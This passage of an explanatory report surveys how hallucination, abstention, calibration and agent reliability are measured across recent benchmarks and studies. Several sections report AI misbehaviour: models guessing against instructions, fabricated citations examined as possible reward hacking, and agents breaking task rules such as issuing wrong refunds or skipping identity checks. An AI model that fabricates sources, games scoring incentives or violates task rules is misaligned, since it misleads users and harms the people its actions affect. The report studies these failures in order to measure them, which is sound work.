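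The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. But the check also cut its wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, so most users would probably prefer the version with the check. With a penalty of 1 stated in the questions, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself, because the check also helps when the evaluator applies a penalty without announcing it. Stating the rule also helps without the check, as every model scored higher under a penalty of 1 when the question mentioned it. With the check, stating the rule prevented a loss of accuracy when errors carried no penalty, but this comparison is less clean because the check itself changed. A model that must always answer cannot abstain, so the researchers instead prompted it to pick the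 better of the two answers.

The models still guessed too often. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

The four models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but other studies found much weaker responses. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a wrong answer would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, including those from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which they were often wrong.

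Wang and colleagues then used a simple outside rule to decide whether each model should answer, by comparing its stated confidence with the correct threshold. This improved every model's score on that exam. GPT-5-mini's average under high penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where a wrong answer loses about one point. All ten models still scored below zero, partly because their stated confidence was far too high and the rule can only act on doubt that a model reports. For Gemini 3 Flash, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

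A prompt's wording can also affect abstention more than the penalty does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention had little room to rise because it was already at 93%, but without the line, the higher threshold lowered it by 5.5 points. An evaluator who saw only the jump to 91% could easily conclude that the models were deciding based on how likely they were to be right.

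Moon's results may not hold for the largest models, but they show that a model can abstain often without following a rule, and that evaluators need to vary the threshold to tell the two apart. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it can estimate its chance of being right.

Training seems to control a model's caution better than instructions do, but only within limits. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models largely ignored penalties stated in prompts, but that training with penalties for wrong answers produced models with different levels of caution. Models trained for a single penalty did better than one model trained to adjust to several. When Moon trained a model on thresholds of 50% and 90%, it answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a threshold of 30%,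 where it should have answered more. Asking it to reply in a few words raised its answer rate at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 90%.

### Errors that missing facts do not explain

Some errors have little to do with rare facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered "2" or "3". The answer is in the question, but language models process text in chunks that usually span several letters, which makes the letters hard to count. The general theorem covers such errors, because a model that represents a task badly will also misclassify answers to it. But the theorem can't predict how common they will be without an estimate of the misclassification rate.

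False citations are harder to explain. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a typical paper or book appears in many places and its singleton rate should be low, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest the reason is that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether incentives might be responsible by asking 12 open models, ranging from pretrained-only versions to finished ones, 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. The questions covered well-known works, obscure works and works that do not exist.

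For obscure works, the share of answers with a false or unsupported citation rose from about 5% in the pretrained versions to 57% in the finished ones. The rate rose about as steeply for well-known works, although Naboulsi had predicted the steepest rise for obscure ones, because inventing a reference helps a model most when it can't recall the real one. Asking for at least two citations raised the rate from 34% to 74% in versions with further training. The same request lowered it from 9% to under 1% in the pretrained versions, though these rarely cited anything.

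So the later stages of training added new errors to the old ones, producing models that cite freely and fabricate some of their citations. Rewards for answers that look well sourced could have caused this, but so could ordinary training to follow instructions, since a model that always complies with a request for two references will invent them if it has none. Naboulsi concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven, and that testing it properly would require changing the reward during training.

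Models also give unsupported answers about documents supplied with the question. Facts that appear only once in the training text don't explain these errors, because the model only has to notice that the document lacks the answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on questions that included two sets of this kind and one set that nobody can answer. Across these three sets, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the time when they should have abstained.

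Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which longer reasoning did not reliably solve the problem. The theory explains little about where a long argument goes wrong, because it classifies each whole response as either valid or an error. One mistaken step can spoil a response even if the model has learned every fact it needs. If a solution takes 50 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole solution will be right only about 60% of the time.

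### Signals of doubt inside a model

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that language models have internal signs of doubt, which affect what they do. Without such signs, better incentives alone might not do much to stop models from guessing. The researchers compared the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on questions where it strongly favoured an answer with its activity on questions where its preference was weak. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on new multiple-choice questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of these questions without intervention, 66.5% when its confidence was pushed down, and 7.0% when it was pushed up.

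But this internal confidence only weakly predicts whether an answer is right. When the share of questions Gemma answered fell from 93% to about a third, its accuracy on the ones it answered rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of 1,000 questions when it had to choose an answer. When the researchers let it abstain and urged caution, it abstained on 56.6% and was right on 69.1% of the rest. For every 100 questions, it gave about 23 fewer wrong answers but also about 34 fewer right ones.

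Nguyen and colleagues studied the processing, before a model writes its first word, that determines whether it answers or abstains. Models process information in a series of layers. In the ten models they examined, the parts that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while the parts that promote abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the tendency to answer. Moderately strengthening the later parts made the models abstain more, but even extreme strengthening did not stop them from answering some unanswerable questions.

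A small separate program that read the activity of these parts made the right choice 81% of the time, compared with 69% when the researchers relied on the model's own tendency. It also cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. So the models contained information about their own limits that their answers did not fully reflect. But the study covers only questions that lack an answer, and a model that has learned a false fact may show no such sign.

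### How much incentives explain

These internal findings fit the claim that scoring encourages models to guess, but neither study tested it by changing the scoring. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested it more directly by changing the reward in training, and how often the models abstained changed as a result. This shows that incentives can produce or reduce guessing, but not that public benchmarks are the reason today's models guess, which would require evidence about how developers choose between versions of a model.

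OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini for accuracy on SimpleQA, and it presents the newer model's lower error rate as an improvement. This is a small piece of evidence that accuracy scores are only one of several pressures on developers. They probably matter, because companies advertise them, but nobody has measured how much.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that obeys stated penalties perfectly might still misjudge an ordinary request. They also sort replies into right, wrong and abstained, which leaves no category for a useful hedge such as "I would guess".

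Without a stated rule, the model has to judge how much an error would matter. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator, and that overstating the capacity is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. A single penalty for a whole test does not reflect these differences. *UtilityBench* (2026) describes scoring such decisions when the harm from an error varies by question as a problem that existing methods have not solved.

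## How factual error and overconfidence are measured

A "hallucination rate" of 50% means little without its denominator. Evaluators can divide the number of wrong answers by all the questions, by the questions the model answered, or by the questions it did not answer correctly, and the results can differ widely.

### One set of answers, three error rates

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 45.

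| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 30% | 5% |
| Wrong answers out of answers given | 33% (30 of 90) | 9% (5 of 55) |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 75% (30 of 40) | 10% (5 of 50) |
| Net score (right answers minus wrong answers) | 30 | 45 |

To know how many wrong answers its customers will receive, a company needs the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. A customer who has just received an answer needs the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which is one in three for model A. When model A doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 75% of the time and abstains the rest of the time.

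Model A is more accurate, but model B does better on every other measure. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and the size of that penalty is a choice. Deducting *L* points for each wrong answer gives model A a score of 60 − 30*L* and model B a score of 50 − 5*L*. They tie at 48 when *L* = 0.4, with model A ahead at lower penalties and model B ahead at higher ones.

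Model A gives 10 more right answers than model B and 25 more wrong ones. These 35 extra answers amount to guesses with a 29% chance of being right, which is the guessing threshold when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.4. Such guesses might be acceptable where errors do little harm, but not in a pharmacy.

Real models show the same trade-off. On a closed-book test in FACTS, a set of factual benchmarks from Google DeepMind, OpenAI's GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and got 64.3% of those it attempted right. OpenAI's older o3 declined only 1.9% and got 58.2% of its attempts right, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. As a share of all the questions, o3 answered slightly more correctly, about 57% compared with 56% for GPT-5.

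Published accounts sometimes give the wrong denominator for the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as wrong answers out of total answers and reports 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination. Those figures can't both be right under that definition, because a model that gets 54% of questions right can get at most 46% wrong. The 88% makes sense as a share of the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which comes to about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions.

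### AA-Omniscience

That 88% comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis that defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

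An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the poor ones. For example, it narrowed a vague question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about the day someone last edited the Python 3.13 documentation, because the date isn't a fact about Python itself. Artificial Analysis also tested models from several companies on the questions to make sure the questions were hard enough. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name or a number.

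The models answer without web search or any other tool. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so a model that guesses does so against instructions. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compares each answer with the official one. For a question about the heat content of coal coke, where the official answer is 24.8 million Btu per ton, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers,

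accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%.

In October 2026 the firm released version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and revised any that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version, though Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. A change in a model's score between versions may therefore be due entirely to the changed questions.

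The table shows results for four leading models on version 1.1, at high or maximum effort. The net scores for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and their accuracy figures are calculated from their net scores and hallucination rates.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers out of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
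| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 68% or more | 19% or less | about 49 or more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 59% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | about 48% or less | 2% to 4% | 46 or less |

The figures for the other two models are limits rather than exact scores. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so its accuracy must be at least the 68% scored by the previous leader, Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon's net score was outside the top three, so it can be no higher than the third-place score of 46.

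Claude Opus 5.5 gives more than three times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 7 more right answers per 100 questions. Their net scores would be equal if each error were penalized by about half a point instead of a full point. Gemini 4 Argon has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models, but a lower net score than Claude Opus 5.5 because it gets far fewer questions right. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) confuses the two measures when it calls Carbon, which had the best net score, the model least likely to hallucinate.

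A high hallucination rate can also make an accurate model look worse than it is. A model that answers 95 questions correctly, answers 4 wrongly and abstains on 1 has a hallucination rate of 80% (4 of the 5 questions it didn't answer correctly), although it gives a wrong answer to only 4 questions in 100.

The opposite distortion makes weak models look better than they are. The original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranks MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, first for low hallucination, with a rate of 1%. This means it abstained or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it did not get right. A model that small is unlikely to know many answers to expert questions. If it got 3 of 100 questions right, got 1 wrong and abstained on 96, its hallucination rate would be 1 in 97, or about 1%, and its net score would be 2. A model that declined every question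 would have a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36 in November 2025.

A model can guess less often without answering fewer questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly.

### Invented terms and species

To score a model's answer to a factual question, researchers need a reliable reference answer, which is hard to find for obscure subjects. Some researchers instead ask about things that do not exist, so any explanation the model gives is false.

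*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses more than 62,000 such names, made by recombining pieces of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry". Jung and Gonen kept a name only if it never appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion words and word fragments from the web, books and academic papers. Their hallucination rate is the share of all queries on which the model did not abstain, so it isn't comparable with the rate in AA-Omniscience.

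Jung and Gonen found that the wording of a question strongly affected whether models abstained. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain about 3% of the time when asked whether an invented term existed, but 35% of the time when asked what the term meant. For Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, the figures were 33% and 87%. Someone who has misremembered a drug's name is more likely to ask what the drug does than whether it exists, so the higher figures are probably closer to ordinary use.

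Training a model for a particular field did not reliably make it more cautious about invented terms in that field. MedGemma, a medical model, explained invented medical terms 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model it resembles. But SaulLM, a legal model, explained invented legal terms 90% of the time, compared with 64% for its general counterpart. These are small models, and the newest in the study date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

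Testing models on invented subjects, such as entermolecule chemistry, gives some indication of how they handle real ones. Models that abstained often on invented names also tended to do so on rare real names, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was only 0.32 for common names.

Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, ran a similar test using 200 invented names for bacterial species. The names ranged from plain English pairs such as "Amber Field" to plausible hybrids such as "*Mycobacterium ferrum*", which attaches an invented ending to a real genus. They asked 57 models to rate their own knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to reply "NA" if the species was not real. The share of invented species that received a rating ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2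 3B. Claiming limited knowledge of an invented species is a less serious error than describing its metabolism, so this rate may overstate how often the models would invent details.

### Documents and long answers

Many people use a model to summarize or search a document they already have. For these uses, the relevant standard is faithfulness, meaning that the document supports what the model writes. One of the FACTS tests gives a model a long document and requires an answer based only on that document.

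A summary that repeats a mistake in the original document is faithful but false. A summary can also be unfaithful even when everything in it is true, for example if a summary of a lease adds a correct statement of housing law. A tenant could easily mistake that addition for a term of the lease.

Long answers are also hard to grade because they can be mostly right. FActScore, a method from 2023, splits a long answer into individual claims, checks each one against a source, and reports the share that the source supports. This share does not show how the errors are spread. If ten answers contain ten claims each and 90 of the 100 claims are right, every answer could have one error, or nine answers could be entirely right and one entirely wrong. A model can also raise its score by saying less, so evaluators need to check whether it left out anything important.

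Some tests fail an entire piece of work for a single serious fabrication. The current version of a legal benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, with tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, checks each finished document against the source files. A document that contains a material hallucination earns no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to how the Louisiana judge treated the brief with seven bad quotations, where the accuracy of the remaining pages was no defence.

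### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

If a model gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, evaluators can measure how useful those scores are. Three measures are common, and a small example shows how they differ. Three systems each answer ten questions and get six right, so they are equally accurate.

| System | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
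|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 50% | 0.24 |
| D | 90% on six answers (five right), 40% on four (one right) | 0.10 | 79% | 0.17 |
| E | 99% on all ten answers | 0.39 | 50% | 0.39 |

To find the calibration error, evaluators group the answers by stated confidence and take the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

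System D was right on 83% of the answers it gave at 90% confidence, a gap of about 7 percentage points. It was right on 25% of the answers it gave at 40% confidence, a gap of 15 points. The weighted average of the two gaps is 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.10.

Discrimination, the same statistic as the AUC for sepsis models, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. System D's six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 15 of them, and the 8 ties count as half each, which gives 19 out of 24, or 79%. Systems C and E have a tie in every pair, so their confidence is no better than chance for picking out errors.

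The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = ((*c*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*c*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*c*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²) / *n*

Lower scores are better. System D beats system C even though it is less well calibrated. Any system that gets six in ten answers right can score 0.24 by always stating 60% confidence. Separating stronger answers from weaker ones lowers system D's score by 0.08 from that baseline, while its poor calibration raises it by 0.01.

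The Brier score also gives a system no reason to exaggerate. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the system states a confidence of *c*, its expected score is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on what the system says, so it does best by stating *c* = *p*.

Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a real system. If a perfectly calibrated system gives ten answers at 80% confidence, exactly eight will be right only about 30% of the time. Otherwise, chance alone produces a gap of at least 10 points between confidence and accuracy. Calibration error also depends on how the evaluator groups the answers, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others in a wide group.

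### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a figure for a model's confidence is to ask the model for one. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the number as it does any other text, and Wang and colleagues found that it could differ from actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

Verbal ratings have the same weakness, since a rating of "extensive" from one model may be worth no more than "moderate" from another. When Münch and colleagues asked models to rate their knowledge of 3,884 real species, GPT-4 claimed extensive knowledge of 111, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini claimed it of 1,391. GPT-4's ratings were also much more closely related than GPT-4o-mini's to how many web pages mention each species. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy in the study, so they can still help a user decide what to check first.

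Evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its words can use them to measure its confidence. But these probabilities reflect confidence in a particular wording. A model that is certain of a date might split its probability between "4 July" and "July 4th", so each would look doubtful on its own.

A third method is to ask the question several times and count how often the answers agree, as Kalai and colleagues did with two attempts. It needs no access to the model's internal workings, but it takes more computation and can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Small programs that read a model's internal activity, like the one Nguyen and colleagues built, avoid the repeated questions but require access that companies rarely give to outsiders. For agents, a confidence estimate has to cover a whole sequence of actions, which is harder to judge than a single answer.

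### Errors in the grading

Most of these tests use a language model to mark the answers. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human markers more closely than three other models did. Its marking instructions are not entirely consistent. Under them, "100.2 million" is correct when the official answer is "100 million", but one example marks "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the official answer is 28. Such cases slightly affect accuracy, but a partial answer carries no penalty.

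Grading errors matter more when a model makes few mistakes. If a model gives 2 wrong answers in 100 and the grader wrongly fails 2 others, its measured error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. Small differences between models with very low error rates therefore call for caution. The FACTS tests average the scores of several grading models to reduce bias, which helps only if the graders do not share biases.

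Graders also ignore some of what a model says when it abstains. In one example from the AA-Omniscience instructions, a model says it does not know who devised a philosophical thought experiment but names two people who might have. The reply counts as not attempted, even though one of the names is right. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that their grader had classed as abstentions and found that 11 contained false information about related subjects. Such a reply could misinform a user even though the test records it as a success.

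GPT-5 wrote the questions in AA-Omniscience, so their style may suit OpenAI's models, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

### Tests without search

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall unaided, but many chatbots now search the web before they answer. In the FACTS tests, GPT-5 scored 77.7% with a search engine and 55.8% from memory. The two tests used different questions, so search may not account for the whole difference. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helped chatbots recognize an invented name, probably because the searches returned no results for the name.

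Search helps less when a term is rare and brings up only a few pages, or when the language has little material online. Some hospitals and government bodies can't let a model search at all because of privacy or security. Searching for the right thing also takes some background knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which a programmer would recognize as the Model Context Protocol. A model that expands it to "Multi Client Persistence" will look up the wrong subject.

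The questions are also deliberately hard, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% does not mean that most of its answers to everyday questions are wrong. Even on the test, it answered at least two-thirds of the expert questions correctly. Audits of live products give a better idea of everyday error rates.

### The cost of abstaining

A test that uses only invented names would give a perfect score to a model that refused every question. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked about common real things, and found that the models with the best scores on invented names tended to abstain more often on real ones. In the bacteria test, GPT-5-nano, which identified all but one of the 200 invented names, also replied "NA" to about twice as many real species as most other models.

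Evaluators can check whether a model abstains too often by making it answer the questions it declined. When forced to answer, GPT-5-mini was right on only about one in eleven of the SimpleQA questions it had declined, compared with about six in ten for GPT-4o in the study by Kumaran and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but counting abstentions alone would have made the two models look about equally careful.

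## How the reliability of agents is measured

An agent that issues refunds or edits files may do the same kind of job thousands of times, often with nobody checking the results. A single benchmark run gives only the agent's average success rate for that run. To learn whether the agent would succeed again, or would still succeed if the request changed slightly, evaluators have to repeat and vary the tasks.

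### Repeated attempts

When evaluators run each task several times, they can report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. Researchers were using pass@k to test code-writing models by 2021, and τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, introduced pass^k in 2024.

If a task succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent,

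pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. The table shows two systems that each succeed on 90% of attempts.

| System | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | more than 99.9% | 43% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed and one never does | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Any system with a 90% average has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%, depending on how its failures are spread across the tasks.

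Evaluators don't know *p*, so they estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. *WRIT* (2026) sets out a method for doing this. If an agent succeeds at a task in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four runs. The four runs form six pairs, and three of them contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average.

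The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on what happens to failed attempts. If a program can check the results, as with a formal proof, one success is enough, so pass@k is suitable. If every attempt takes effect, as when many customers make the same request, pass^k is more useful to a company. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) keeps the average success rate, pass@1, as a central measure because users want an agent to do the task the first time they ask.

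*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to an application. A simulated customer or employee supplied some of the details only if the agent asked for them. The agent succeeded if the company's records ended up with no wrong, missing or extra changes. On some tasks, its final message also had to meet requirements.

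Claude Opus 5 had the best average success rate, at 66.5%. It completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs and averaged about 36% on the rest. If every task had had the same 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed only about one task in 3,500 in all 20 runs. Its reliability therefore varied widely between tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, averaged 51.7%. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so it succeeded on some runs and failed on others for more than three-quarters of the tasks.

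In many of the failed attempts, the agent made valid changes to the records and ended the conversation without any technical error, but the records were still wrong. A company that watched only for crashes and error messages would have missed these failures.

Repeating a test also shows how much a published result depends on luck. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 of 87 tasks passed at least once in five runs, but only 12 passed every time. Tasks that had passed in the original recorded run tended to do worse when repeated, and tasks that had failed tended to do better. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall average stayed about the same. On a set of 50 tasks, the share whose scores varied between runs ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another.

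Some agents' results hardly vary on certain tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, found that GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal on one group of tasks, meaning it succeeded on each task in either all three attempts or none. On a different group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% and every time on 31%.

### Long chains of steps

An agent's task may take dozens of steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right and the agent never corrects a mistake, it will complete a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

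This calculation underestimates the success rate of many agents because they can notice and repair errors. A coding agent that runs its program and sees it crash can try again. If an agent repairs nine in ten of its errors, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from METR, attributes models' growing ability to complete long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

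Errors also tend to occur in the same tasks, since an agent that misunderstands a request may get every later step wrong. In the extreme case, the agent fails at every step of one task in a hundred and makes no errors in the other 99. The success rate per step is still 99%, but the agent now completes 99% of its tasks.

When one agent checks another, clustered errors make the check less effective. If two agents each miss 10% of errors independently, they will both miss only 1% of them. If they share blind spots, they could both miss as many as 10%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate agents without evidence that their failures are independent.

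Neither correction nor clustering helps much when a single step does permanent damage. An agent that deletes the wrong files at step 40 may recognize the mistake at step 41 but can't undo it without a backup.

### Testing agents under varied conditions

Repeating an identical task doesn't show how an agent handles a reworded request or a broken tool. Rabanser and colleagues tested for both in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Their twelve metrics, adapted from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields, cover four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

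Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps, and each question has one correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

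Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on the company's servers. They also tried five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the data and tools, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

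**Consistency.** If an agent succeeds on a share *p̂* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency for that task is

(2*p̂* − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Because an agent can fail consistently, the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

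An earlier draft of the paper used a formula that overestimated the variation between runs. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, any task without five identical results scored zero for consistency, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. The final paper corrects the formula, and its consistency scores replace the range of 30% to 75% given in the researchers' essay on the draft.

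Other metrics measure how similar the runs were in the types of action the agent took, the order of those actions, and the time and money it used.

**Robustness.** This is the share of an agent's accuracy that survives a change in conditions:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy

If rewording the requests lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, its robustness is 72/80, or 0.9. The researchers cap the ratio at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better under the changed conditions.

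**Predictability.** The researchers measure calibration and discrimination from the agent's confidence ratings, and use the Brier score to summarize both.

**Safety.** Here, safety covers only the harm an agent does when it breaks a rule during an ordinary task. A language model reads the record of each task and looks for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. The risk is

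risk = chance of a violation × average severity of the violations

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If an agent breaks a rule on 4% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5, its risk score is 0.02. An agent that breaks a rule on 2% of tasks, always with high severity, has the same score, though many companies would find it much more worrying. The scale treats a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one, although deleting a database could easily cost thousands of times more than misfiling a document.

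Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, partly because averages can hide rare disasters. The score is the average of the other three dimensions.

### Results for 15 agents

Reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

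Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* gives the scores of all 15 agents on that benchmark. The table shows the lowest and highest score for each measure. Every measure except accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is best.

| Measure on GAIA | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 79.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Same types of action | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.53 | 0.79 |
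| Similar use of time and money | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Robustness to tool failures | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to format changes | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The least accurate agent tied for the highest outcome consistency score because it failed most questions every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem.

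Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a more stable order in agents that call tools through fixed forms, with an average similarity of 0.87 between runs. GAIA's open-ended web searches may leave more room to vary the order. The details agents entered in the fixed forms were less stable, with a similarity of 0.69. Checking that an agent followed the usual procedure therefore isn't enough, since two runs can call the same refund tool at the same point and enter different amounts.

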